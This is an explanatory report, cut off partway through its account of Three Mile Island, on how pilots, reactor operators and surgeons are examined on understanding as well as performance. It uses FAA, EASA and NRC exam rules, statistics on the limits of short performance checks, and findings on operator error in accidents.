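# Why human certification tests operators' understanding and not just performance

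## What pilots, reactor operators and surgeons are examined on

Pilots, reactor operators and surgeons must pass examinations before they can work without supervision. Besides showing that they can do the job, candidates answer written questions, and usually spoken ones, about how things work and why they would act as they do. The usual justification is that a short performance test cannot include every rare emergency, and that someone who understands the system will cope better with one that nobody rehearsed.

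*Private Pilot* (2018), a since-replaced certification standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested whether candidates could glide a light airplane after engine failure and whether they understood the glide. They had to stay within 10 knots of the recommended speed. They also had to understand how that speed relates to the distance the airplane can cover, how it differs from the speed at which the airplane sinks most slowly, and how wind affects the result. A candidate could hold the recommended speed without knowing any of this, but the knowledge matters in a strong headwind, when the airplane gets farther over the ground by flying somewhat faster than the speed in the manual.

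In a performance check, such as flying a glide, the candidate does the job, or a simulated part of it, while an examiner watches. A theory exam is a written test of facts, principles and how the system works. In an oral exam, an examiner asks for reasons, follows up on the answers and changes the scenario.

Candidates also have several kinds of knowledge, and an exam can test one while missing another. Procedure knowledge is knowing which steps to take in a given situation, such as cutting off the fuel and then working through the rest of the checklist when an engine catches fire in flight. A device model is knowing what the parts of a system are and how they connect, well enough to work out what an action will do. For example, an airspeed indicator compares the pressure of the air ramming into a forward-facing tube with the pressure of the still air outside. A pilot who knows this can work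 out that if ice seals the tube completely, the indicated speed will rise in a climb even though the airplane is going no faster, because the trapped pressure stays the same while the outside pressure falls. Principles are the general science behind a system, such as the fact that a wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, whatever the speed. A device model or a set of principles counts as conceptual understanding if the person can use it to explain, predict and choose actions.

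A novel emergency is a dangerous event that the operator has not practised and that no procedure fully fits. An example is a crew losing both engines when the plane is too low for them to finish a checklist written for cruising altitude. Knowing procedures helps less in such an emergency, but whether conceptual understanding helps more is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the design of the exams.

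A good part of any theory exam belongs to none of these kinds and tests facts to be learned, such as how long a medical certificate stays valid or what a chart symbol means. A high mark in theory is therefore evidence of a device model only if the questions require one.

### Pilots

Candidates for the US private pilot certificate, the licence for people who fly for their own purposes and not for pay, first take a theory exam that the FAA calls the knowledge test. The FAA's *Airman Knowledge Testing Matrix* (2025) lists 60 questions, a time limit of two hours and a pass mark of 70. To take the test, a candidate must bring a flight school's graduation certificate or an instructor's written statement that the candidate is ready. Every question is multiple-choice with one correct answer, and the FAA writes the questions so that no answer depends on another. The test may also contain some unscored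 questions that the agency is trying out.

If all 60 questions count equally, a new pilot could pass with 18 wrong answers. The test centre prints a report with a code for each missed question. According to the FAA's *Airman Certification Standards Companion Guide for Pilots* (2023), the examiner reads this report and assesses the weak areas in the oral part of the practical test. The codes are specific. PA.I.D.K4, for instance, refers to the private pilot airplane standard (PA), the chapter on preflight preparation (I), the task of planning a cross-country flight (D), and the fourth item of knowledge under that task (K4).

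The practical test has a ground portion, which pilots call the oral, and a flight portion. The FAA's *Airman Certification Standards (ACS) Frequently Asked Questions for Applicants, Instructors, and Evaluators* (2017) distinguishes the purposes of these two portions and the written test. The written test examines subject knowledge. In the ground portion, the examiner returns to subjects the candidate missed on the written test and uses scenarios to find out whether the candidate can apply them. In the flight portion, the candidate performs tasks and manoeuvres within set limits. For example, the 2018 standard for an emergency descent required the candidate to bank between 30 and 45 degrees and level off within 100 feet of the altitude the examiner had named.

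The division is less tidy in practice because the examiner asks questions throughout the practical test, in the air as well as on the ground. For some topics, the FAA expects the examiner to have the candidate describe or explain. For others, the examiner describes a situation and the candidate has to work out what follows. *Checkride*, from the pilots' association AOPA, tells candidates to bring the maintenance logbooks and to expect questions about the aircraft's documents and their expiry dates, which are facts they can look up. It also tells them that they need to understand how an equipment failure might affect their flight and what they could do about it, which requires a device model.

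The testing standards, called the Airman Certification Standards, set out the knowledge, then the risk management, then the skill required for every task. The FAA sums this up as what a pilot must "know, consider, and do". The task called Systems and Equipment Malfunctions most directly tests a private pilot's understanding of the machine. Its current text, which the FAA reprints in its companion guide, contains the following.

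| Kind of element | What the candidate must show |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | What can make this type of engine lose some or all of its power; faults in the electrical system, the vacuum and pressure instruments, the pitot-static system (which feeds the airspeed indicator and altimeter), the electronic displays, the landing gear or flaps, and the trim; what causes smoke or fire on board and what to do about it; other systems peculiar to the aircraft; a door or window that comes open |
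| Risk management | Handling the risks that come with using checklists, with distraction and disorientation, with an aircraft in an attitude or at a speed the pilot did not intend, and with being startled |
| Skill | Working out the right action in simulated emergencies that the examiner picks from at least three of the knowledge topics; completing the checklist |

The 2018 edition listed symptoms and conditions, such as a rough engine, icing, loss of oil pressure and fuel starvation. The current edition replaces that list with the causes of power loss. The 2018 edition also gave failure to use the proper checklist as a risk element. The FAA came to think that such phrases merely repeated the skill elements and left examiners little room to explore what candidates understood about risk. The current phrase, checklist usage, gives examiners that room. Both changes shift the task from noticing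 lapses to discussing why things go wrong.

The skill element has also changed from describing the right action to determining it. But an examiner cannot start a real engine fire, so a candidate may well show much of this skill by talking. Explanation is therefore already part of the performance check for dangerous events in a real airplane.

Examiners also test only a sample of the topics. Three are enough for the malfunctions task. In the weather task of the FAA's *Private Pilot Airplane Airman Certification Standards* (2024), the meteorology element has twelve parts, including atmospheric stability, heat exchange, thunderstorms, icing and fog. An examiner who selects that element must cover at least three of them. The candidate then analyses at least three such conditions and uses the weather information to decide whether to fly. This requires the candidate to apply the principles to a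 decision, though most of the twelve parts may not come up.

The FAA's *Airman Certification Standards and Practical Test Standards for Airmen Incorporation by Reference* (2024) made 30 pilot and instructor standards part of the agency's regulations, which gives them the force of law. The FAA adopted the rule after public notice and comment, and says it made no major change of substance to the tests already in use.

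Future airline pilots in Europe face a much larger body of written theory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps a central bank of some 10,000 multiple-choice questions, described in its *European Central Question Bank (ECQB)*. National authorities use it to examine professional pilots and candidates for the instrument rating, the qualification for flying without outside visual references. A candidate for the airline licence on aeroplanes sits exams in 13 subjects. Some, such as principles of flight, are science. Two papers on aircraft general knowledge, one on airframe, systems and engines and the other on instruments, come close to testing a device model. Air law and operational procedures do not, and EASA notes that a significant portion of the syllabus tests knowledge of European legislation and international standards.

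*EASA Exams & UK CAA Exams and Pilot Licences explained*, a summary by the training school Bristol Groundschool, lists 80 questions in two hours for the systems paper, 84 in two hours for meteorology, and 55 in two and a quarter hours for general navigation. Ten of the 13 aeroplane papers together have 549 questions and take 17 hours. The US airline transport test has 125 questions and takes three and a half hours. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because an American on the way to the airlines has normally also taken the private, instrument and commercial tests. All four tests together have 345 questions and take ten hours, still well below the European total. But the American also takes a practical test, which includes an oral part, at each of those stages.

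The United Kingdom left the EASA system at the end of 2020 and keeps its own question bank. Its exams have so far stayed close to the European ones, and Bristol Groundschool publishes one table of question counts and exam times for both.

### Memorised answers

A multiple-choice exam that draws on a stock of questions encourages candidates to pass by memorising likely questions and answers. This was a standing complaint in the United States, and the FAA repeated it in its own publications. According to the FAA, many people in aviation thought the knowledge test contained too many trivial, outdated, overly broad or irrelevant questions, and so regarded it as "a rote memorization exercise" with little connection to real flying. The complaint was at least as much about the questions as about the candidates, since memorising the answer is a sensible way to prepare for a question that has nothing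 to do with flying.

The FAA convened a committee of industry experts in September 2011 to fix the test. The committee quickly traced the problem to the lack of a written standard for what a pilot needed to know. The agency had long had one for flying skill, the Practical Test Standards. The committee considered proposing a separate knowledge standard but decided against it, fearing that the two documents would become inconsistent over time. It recommended instead that the FAA add knowledge and risk management to each flying task in the existing standard. The first revised standard, for private pilots of airplanes, took effect in June 2016.

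The FAA's *Airman Certification Standards (ACS) Frequently Asked Questions for Applicants, Instructors, and Evaluators* (2015) explains how the new standard was supposed to stop people from memorising test questions. Every question would correspond to a coded item in the standard, and every item would belong to a task that pilots really perform. Test preparation would then be a review of the ground school course instead of a separate step in which people learned questions only to pass. The agency also relied on an idea from adult education, that adults learn well when they can see what the knowledge is for.

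Critics of the reform said the real problem was poor handling of the airplane. The FAA replied that even a pilot with superb handling skills is at risk after accidentally flying into cloud because of weak weather knowledge or poor judgement. It pointed to three leading factors in fatal accidents in private and recreational flying: manoeuvring, continuing to fly visually into bad weather, and losing control on takeoff. According to the FAA, all three imply some lack of knowledge, skill and risk management together. This is plausible for the weather accidents, but a list of accident types does not by itself establish what the pilots knew, and poor handling explains loss of control on takeoff at least as well.

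The FAA also protects its tests by keeping live questions confidential, a policy confirmed in its *Airman Testing Community Advisory* (August 2026). FAA specialists and the testing contractor study how each question performs and read the comments that candidates leave during the test. The FAA is also building charts and images into questions, and does not let anyone preview the images in live use. The advisory includes five sample questions with the new images, all about reading charts. In one, the candidate reads the lowest permitted crossing altitude over a radio beacon from a chart; in another, the candidate identifies a military training route from its label. A candidate could answer all five without knowing anything about how an airplane works, though they were chosen to illustrate the images and may not be typical.

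Secrecy has not ended the trade in practice questions. *Update to Private Pilot Test* (2025), from the publisher ASA, acknowledges that the FAA's database is closed to the public but still offers readers "a comprehensive representation of FAA questions". The American system also has an oral part, in which an examiner who suspects a memorised answer can ask why or change the case, and rote preparation is far less useful for follow-up questions that nobody has written down.

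EASA gave different reasons for the European reform. According to its *Explanatory Note to Decision 2018/001/R* (2018), the theory syllabus needed revision because its last significant technical update dated from 2006, and there was new technology and newer thinking about training. Memorising was not an official reason, but one part of the reform is relevant to it. EASA added Area 100 (knowledge, skills and attitudes), which covers the student's ability to apply knowledge across subjects. The training school assesses this area itself, without a central exam, before the student may sit the final theory exams.

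That condition has since become routine. In its *ECQB Update January 2024* (2024), EASA expects candidates to have a statement from their school that they have completed Area 100 before they first attempt their final subjects. The UK CAA has a similar provision covering the Area 100 assessments and a mental arithmetic test.

So Europe has schools check applied understanding and has left the central exams as they were. EASA did consider scenario-based questions for the central exams, but in 2018 it wanted more time to study their effects. An obvious weakness is that a school assessing its own paying students has more of a stake in the result than a government examiner does. Question banks also remain in heavy use. Aviationexam's *EASA ATPL Question Bank* advertises real exam questions from 2026 sittings and promises to process users' feedback promptly. EASA keeps the central bank confidential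 and says it will investigate leaks. The course seller Airhead ATPL, in *13 ATPL Exams Ranked*, looked at pass rates for around 400 candidates of one authority over nine months in 2022 and believed that nearly all of them used question banks extensively. Both firms sell exam preparation, and Airhead's statement is an impression rather than a count, but neither firm would have much reason to mention question banks if candidates had stopped using them.

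An explanation is evidence of understanding only when the candidate has to produce it for the case at hand. Otherwise, the candidate can look it up and read it out. In 2026 the FAA reworked the practical tests for aircraft mechanics to rely less on "look up and explain" questions, and tied the questions to the repair project on the bench.

### Reactor operators

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run power reactors. Reactor operators handle the controls under the direction of senior reactor operators. Part 55 of the NRC's regulations sets the content of their exams and is unusually explicit that operators must know why the plant behaves as it does. The NRC tightened its operator exams after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

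Section 55.41 lists 14 topics for the operators' written exam. The first covers the principles of reactor theory, such as how fission multiplies neutrons and how control rods affect the reaction, and the last covers the principles of heat transfer, thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. The topics in between include the design of the core and cooling systems, and the control and safety systems with their signals, interlocks and ways of failing, which together make up a device model of the plant. Normal, abnormal and emergency procedures make up just one of the 14 topics. Section 55.43 adds seven topics for senior operators. One covers the operating limits in the plant's licence and the reasons for them, and another covers how to assess the state of the plant and choose the right procedure.

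Section 55.45 covers the operating test, which has 13 items ranging from starting the reactor to working as part of a control room team. The candidate must demonstrate "an understanding of and the ability to perform" the necessary actions, so by law even the performance check is partly a test of understanding.

Early in training, a candidate for a reactor operator's licence takes a generic fundamentals exam, a multiple-choice paper on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. It has separate versions for pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors but does not cover any particular plant. The plant-specific written exam comes near the end of training. It has 75 multiple-choice questions for operators and 25 more for senior operators, with a pass mark of 80 percent. The plant's owner usually drafts this exam, and the NRC reviews and approves it.

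NUREG-1021, the NRC's manual of examination standards, sets the rules for drafting exam questions. It sorts questions into those a candidate can answer from memory, those that need comprehension, and those that need analysis or application. Between 50 and 60 percent of the questions on the operator's exam must go beyond memory, and the share may be higher for the senior operator's additional questions.

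A memory question might require the candidate to state the pressure at which a certain relief valve opens. A comprehension question might describe a pressurised-water reactor that is running steadily, with nobody moving the control rods, when the water returning to the steam generators turns colder than usual. The candidate has to say whether reactor power rises or falls. It rises, because the colder water draws more heat out of the reactor's own coolant, and cooler, denser coolant is better at slowing neutrons to the speeds at which they cause fission. A candidate can work this out without having met the case before, but could also have memorised the answer. An analysis question might present four alarms and a set of meter readings, and require the candidate to identify the one failure that explains them all and then the action to take.

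Memorised reasoning is a problem for exams in general, because a candidate who has already seen a question can answer it from recall, without understanding. The NRC therefore limits the reuse of questions. No more than 75 percent may come unchanged from existing banks, at least 10 percent must be new, and the rest must be new or significantly modified. These limits make rote preparation less useful, but a candidate who had memorised the whole bank would still start with a large advantage.

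The operating test has two parts. One part takes place in a simulator that replicates the plant's control room, where a small crew of candidates works through scenarios. A scenario typically starts with routine operation, adds a series of instrument or component failures, and builds up to a major event. The examiners grade how well each candidate diagnoses events, uses procedures, operates the controls and communicates. They also grade senior candidates on how they direct the crew and apply the licence limits.

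The other part is the walk-through, in which a candidate does tasks one at a time. An operator candidate does four administrative tasks, eight on control room systems and three in the plant. For the plant tasks, the candidate usually goes to the real equipment and shows what he or she would do, without operating it. In several of the system tasks, the expected method fails partway, and the candidate has to notice and finish the task another approved way. If an action leaves doubt about what the candidate knows, the examiner can ask follow-up questions.

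These alternate-path tasks surprise candidates more than any other part of the exam, but they are still not very close to a novel emergency as defined above. Although candidates do not know which step will fail, an approved response exists. The same is true of most simulator scenarios, because examiners need an agreed correct response to grade a scenario.

Part 55 developed around large reactors that need people to act correctly in an accident. Some newer designs are meant to shut down and cool themselves without human help. In October 2024 the NRC published a proposed rule for such designs, Part 53, in which the depth of the exam depends on how much the plant relies on its operators. The proposal keeps individually licensed operators and senior operators for plants where safety still depends on human action, and creates a lighter category, the generally licensed reactor operator, for plants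 that can deal with accidents by themselves. The plant's owner trains and tests generally licensed operators under an NRC-approved programme, and they do not have to apply individually to the NRC or take an exam given by it.

The proposal shows fairly clearly why the existing exams test theory. The NRC was ready to relax the exam for better reactors because it treats the operator's understanding as a safeguard, and a plant with other safeguards may need less of it. If the NRC considered theory part of being a competent operator of any reactor, a better reactor would be no reason to relax the exam. The lighter category still requires training and testing, but makes the owner responsible for them.

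### Surgeons

Unlike pilots and reactor operators, surgeons are legally required to pass an examination in general medicine rather than in their own specialty. To practise in the United States, a doctor needs a licence from a state medical board. For most doctors this means passing the three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which cover the basic sciences, clinical knowledge and patient management, and completing a period of supervised training after medical school. The licence names no specialty. In practice, hospitals keep unqualified doctors out of the operating room by deciding which procedures each doctor may perform there.

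Board certification is a separate, voluntary step. A surgeon may lawfully operate without a certificate from the American Board of Surgery, a private non-profit, although many hospitals and insurers expect one. The board's general surgery certificate requires two exams after residency, which is at least five years of supervised specialty training. The written exam, called the qualifying exam, takes a day and has about 300 multiple-choice questions on surgical knowledge and its scientific basis.

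The oral exam, called the certifying exam, has long consisted of three half-hour sessions, each with two examiners. The examiners describe a patient, and the candidate says what tests to order, whether to operate and how. The examiners then change the case, for example with an unexpected scan result or a drop in the patient's blood pressure two days after the operation, and the candidate must say what has probably gone wrong and what to do next. This is the most purely oral exam among the three professions, because the examiners judge only the conversation, while pilot examiners also watch the candidate fly.

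The board never watches candidates operate and relies on the training programme to assess their operating skill. A resident must log at least 850 operations, supervising surgeons rate the resident's work over the years, and the programme director vouches to the board that the resident is ready. The main standardised test of manual skill is Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, a programme for keyhole technique that the board requires candidates to pass. It has a written paper and five timed tasks in a training box, such as moving pegs, cutting out a marked circle and tying knots with long instruments. The tasks establish basic dexterity but do not involve any bleeding.

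In surgery, outside examiners test understanding, while performance is judged by people who trained the candidate and work alongside him or her. They see hundreds of operations, whereas a pilot's examiner sees a single flight, but they may find it hard to fail a colleague in the fifth year. European pilot training reverses this arrangement in one respect, because the school judges applied understanding, while the authority sets the formal theory papers.

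Britain, much like the United States, assesses surgeons' operating separately from their exam. Near the end of specialist training, a surgeon takes the intercollegiate specialty exam, which leads to the fellowship known as FRCS. Its first section is a computer-based written exam and its second is oral and clinical. Senior surgeons assess operating in the workplace, where they watch trainees perform particular operations and complete a structured assessment for each. American surgeons may legally decline to take their exam, but the British exam is close to compulsory because it is part of the normal route onto the General Medical Council's specialist register. A surgeon must be on that register to hold a permanent consultant post in the National Health Service.

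The table sets out who tests what in each system.

| Candidate | Theory exam | Oral exam | Performance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US private pilot | FAA knowledge test: 60 multiple-choice questions | FAA inspector or designated examiner, on the ground and during the flight | The same examiner watches a flight in a real airplane |
| European airline pilot | National authorities: 13 subjects from EASA's question bank | No oral in the central theory papers; the school assesses applied understanding (Area 100) | Separate skill test with an examiner |
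| US reactor operator | Generic fundamentals exam, then 75 plant-specific questions that the NRC approves | No separate oral; examiners ask follow-up questions in the operating test | NRC examiners watch simulator scenarios and a walk-through |
| US general surgeon | State licence: general medical exams. Board certificate: about 300 multiple-choice questions | American Board of Surgery: three half-hour sessions on patient cases | Training programme observes real operations; separate test of keyhole technique in a training box |
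| UK surgeon | First section of the intercollegiate specialty exam | Second section, oral and clinical | Senior surgeons assess operations in the workplace |

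## Why a performance check alone says little about rare emergencies

An examiner can watch a candidate handle only a few emergencies, and the US private pilot test may include just three. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021, Revision 12, 2021) requires only a "representative sampling" of the 13 items in the operating test. A candidate who makes no mistakes in such a short check may still be poor at emergencies. For example, someone who mishandles one emergency in five has a 33 percent chance of handling five in a row correctly.

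The same reasoning in reverse gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a candidate with a clean record. Let p be the chance that the candidate mishandles an emergency. If the emergencies are independent, so that success in one does not change the odds in the next, the chance of handling n of them without failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A candidate with a higher failure rate would have a clean record less than one time in 20.

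| Emergencies handled, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial records no case of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that a trial with no cases does not show that the drug is harmless, but that the rule gives an upper limit on the risk. The bound is a limit, not an estimate, and most candidates who handle five emergencies without failing probably have a failure rate well below 45 percent.

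In another respect, the bound is too generous. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule of three also applies within subgroups, such as patients of one age group. Emergencies have subgroups too, so a candidate who has handled an engine failure, a fire, an electrical fault, a jammed flap and a blocked airspeed tube has handled five emergencies but only one fire. With one trial, the upper bound on the candidate's failure rate in fires is 95 percent. A rehearsed check includes no trials of novel emergencies.

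Examiners can test only a few emergencies, but they can choose them well. The NRC has test writers consult the plant's risk assessment to find the accident sequences that contribute most to the chance of core damage. This makes the sample a better test of how operators would handle dangers that analysts have foreseen, but not those missing from the risk assessment.

### The same limit in software

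Engineers met this problem when they began putting computers in control of aircraft and reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. It first treats the software as a black box, checking its outputs without looking inside, much as an examiner watches a candidate. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years, on average, to appear.

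Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults are the ones that appear least often. Butler and Finelli used the failure records of six experimental programs to project how long testers would need to find the last fault that had to be removed. Their projections ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how long an observer with no prior opinion should expect a program to keep running after watching it run without failure. After t hours without failure, the observer should give the program an even chance of running for another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify giving it an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting another million. To be confident of a million hours after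 testing for a thousand, an observer would need to have been nearly that confident before the test began.

Examiners start with an opinion about a human candidate because they know how thousands of similarly trained people have turned out. The observer in the calculation lacks this knowledge, which is the main reason not to take the 45 percent bound at face value. But few of those earlier candidates ever faced a novel emergency, so their record is mostly evidence about ordinary work.

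Nobody expects a pilot to fail only once in a billion hours, but people are harder to test than software. Software can run day and night on many machines, and what testers learn about one copy holds for the others. Each human candidate must be tested separately, and each simulated emergency takes up an examiner's time, so a performance check can only rule out failure rates of tens of percent or more. The same arithmetic determines how many miles driverless cars would need to cover to prove that they are safe.

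Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their main point but noted that testers could now simulate far longer runs. The doubts then shift to whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The same doubts apply to a control room simulator, where more scenarios help only if the simulator behaves like the plant and the examiners know what the crew should have done.

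Aviation regulators dealt with the limit by certifying software on the quality of its development process. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that the regulators required a very low failure rate and then, since nobody could prove it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". The same objection could apply to theory exams, because the weakness of a performance check for rare emergencies is not evidence that a written exam does better.

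They also found that combining several kinds of evidence, such as a clean test and a developer's good record, raised confidence only modestly. But that result concerned extremely low failure rates, which are harder to establish than whether a candidate understands the machine.

### Emergencies that no rule covers

An exam adds to a performance check only if it measures an ability that matters in an emergency and that the check misses. Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described a candidate in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), which distinguishes three levels at which people control a system. At the skill level, they act smoothly and without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle. At the rule level, they recognise a situation and apply a stored rule or procedure. At the knowledge level, no known rule fits, so they have to set a goal, think of possible plans and predict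 the effect of each using a mental model of the system, which this report calls a device model.

Rasmussen gives the example of an operator reading a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve. At the skill level, the operator keeps the needle at the set point. At the rule level, the operator sees that the valve is closed but the needle is not at zero, and recalibrates the meter. If the meter still shows flow after that, the operator has no rule left to apply and must think about what could be causing it, such as a leak. Someone who had learned only the first two responses would look fully competent until that point.

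Rasmussen used the term "sign" for a reading that triggers a known response, and argued that people cannot use signs to predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. He cited testimony from the Three Mile Island operators, one of whom had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure written for the accidents the designers expected. He also observed that skill and rule use are much easier to evaluate by experiment than performance in unfamiliar situations. A performance check is likewise biased towards responses that a rule defines.

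Automation makes the knowledge level more important. Bainbridge's central observation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave people "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She argued that operators can devise a new strategy only if they know the process well enough. Reliable automation also gives them less practice, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained three decades later, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

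A theory exam also tests only a sample of what an operator needs to know. The NRC, for example, draws its questions on reactor fundamentals from a catalogue of knowledge statements. But a single principle can apply to many emergencies, while a successful drill is evidence mainly about the emergency it simulates. An operator who understands why colder coolant raises the power of a pressurised-water reactor can use the idea when a steam valve sticks open, a steam pipe breaks, or some unforeseen fault cools the reactor.

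Rasmussen and Bainbridge explain how understanding could help, but neither measured whether people who passed theory exams handled novel emergencies better.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how much a theory exam could add. Of 2,000 candidates, half have a working device model. Those who have one handle 80 percent of novel emergencies, and the others handle 40 percent. Candidates rehearse the performance check, so nearly all of them pass it, including 95 percent of those with a device model and 90 percent of the others. On the theory exam, 90 percent of those with a device model pass, compared with 30 percent of the others. Within each group, passing one test does not affect the chance of passing the other.

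| Candidates | With a device model | Without | Share with a device model | Novel emergencies handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 60% |
| Passed the check | 950 | 900 | 51% | 61% |
| Passed the check and the theory exam | 855 | 270 | 76% | 70% |
| The same, if rote preparation lets 80% of those without a device model pass the exam | 855 | 720 | 54% | 62% |

Passing the check says almost nothing about whether a candidate has a device model, because candidates with and without one pass at nearly the same rate. Candidates with a device model are three times as likely to pass the theory exam, so adding the exam raises their share among those who pass from 51 to 76 percent. However, 95 candidates who have a device model and passed the check fail the exam. In the last row, rote preparation removes most of the exam's benefit, even though its content and pass mark stay the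 same.

The case for the exam depends on two premises: that the exam separates people who understand the system from people who do not, and that understanding helps in novel emergencies. The last row of the table shows what happens when the first premise is weak. Researchers have tested the second by teaching theory to some trainees and not to others. If people with and without a device model both handled 60 percent of novel emergencies, the exam would still raise the share with a device model to 76 percent, but the people who passed would handle the same 60 percent.

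The exam's benefit is the increase in the share of people with a device model multiplied by the advantage that a device model gives. Here the share rises by about 25 percentage points and the advantage is 40 points, so the benefit is about 10 points. If the advantage were only 10 points, the benefit would be about 2.5 points.

### Procedures, design and simulation

Even if both premises hold, the time and money spent on theory might prevent more accidents if spent elsewhere. In the invented example, people who have passed only the performance check mishandle about 39 of every 100 novel emergencies, and the theory exam reduces this to about 30. A design change that prevented a quarter of these emergencies would do about as much good. It would also protect the public from mistakes by operators who qualified years ago, which a new entrance exam cannot do. Better procedures could have a similar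 effect by turning some novel emergencies into ones that operators have practised.

Nuclear engineering already relies heavily on design for safety. Littlewood and Strigini described British guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. The plant needed separate safety mechanisms, so that its safety did not depend on proving that any one part was nearly perfect. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process. The NRC follows similar reasoning in proposing lighter operator exams at reactors that can deal with accidents by themselves.

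More varied simulation may be a stronger alternative to the theory exam, because it tests the ability directly. Suppose the check in the invented example also included one emergency that the candidate had never practised. Among those who handled it, 68 percent would have a device model, and the group would handle, on average, 67 percent of further novel emergencies. With two such emergencies, the figures for those who handled both would be 81 and 72 percent, slightly better than adding the theory exam. This assumes that the simulated emergencies are new to the candidate, that examiners can grade them, and that handling one does not affect the chance of handling the other except through the device model. Leaked scenarios would undermine the simulation much as leaked questions would undermine the exam.

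Bainbridge also criticized classroom theory. She argued that knowledge of a process develops through use and feedback, and that people who are taught it in lectures without suitable practice will probably not understand much of it or remember it. An operator may need this knowledge many years after the exam, and she compared it to a school subject that someone once passed and has not thought about since. She still wanted operators to know the process, so her objection was to teaching and testing theory apart from practice.

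The alternatives have weaknesses too. Extra safeguards help less if they fail together. Butler and Finelli recounted an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder, so a failure in one version makes a failure in another more likely. An emergency that defeats the first safeguard may also be hard for the second. Hollnagel and Dekker's *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024) extended Bainbridge's idea of a solution that makes the problem worse to training, procedures and design.

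Simulation cannot include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore proposed teaching operators general strategies. The trainer would present rare events that the trainees don't know about, so that they practise using their knowledge of the system to solve a problem.

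## What accident investigations found about operators' understanding

Bainbridge's proposal assumes that operators who know the system well enough can work out what is wrong in a rare event. Investigators have reconstructed a few real emergencies in enough detail to show what the crew saw, believed and did, and therefore whether a lack of knowledge was the problem.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, part of the reactor core melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission, reconstructed that morning's events from plant records and the operators' testimony.

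The misleading instrument showed the water level in the pressuriser, a tall tank connected to the pipes that carry cooling water through the reactor. The tank holds water with a cushion of steam above it, and operators control the pressure of the whole system by heating or cooling its contents. Normally the rest of the system contains only liquid, because a pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch keeps the water from boiling. As long as that is true, the level in the tank shows whether the system has enough water. The operators relied on it because they had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself. Their instructors had also taught them never to let the tank fill completely, or "go solid", because without the steam cushion the pressure is hard to control and may damage the system.

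Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied the steam generators with water stopped. The reactor coolant heated up and expanded, raising the pressure until a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, as intended. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

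Coolant was now escaping, yet the level in the pressuriser rose. At first it rose because the operators had started an extra pump, which added water faster than the valve let it out. Then the steam generators boiled dry because valves on both of their emergency water lines were closed, and the coolant heated up and expanded again. The pressure kept falling. Water at 600°F is liquid at 2,155 psi but boils at about 1,540 psi, and after five and a half minutes the coolant began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressuriser. The level was now rising because steam was replacing the water around the fuel.

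Two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started automatically and began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the operator Edward Frederick shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he thought "we were soon going to have a solid system", meaning one completely full of water. The crew then began draining water as well. The relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and by 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water. The commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the crew had left the emergency pumps running, even with the valve stuck open.

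The crew had other signs of a leak, and explained away or overlooked each of them.

| Sign | What it meant | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F | Steam was still flowing through the valve | The valve often leaked a little, and the pipe was still hot from when the valve had opened |
| An alarm at 4:11 for high water in the reactor building's sump | Coolant was collecting on the floor | They did not know where the water came from, and later stopped the sump pumps |
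| A high neutron count at 4:20 | Steam bubbles had formed in the core | They did not see its significance |
| Violent shaking of the main coolant pumps after 5:00 | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | They feared for the pumps and switched them off |

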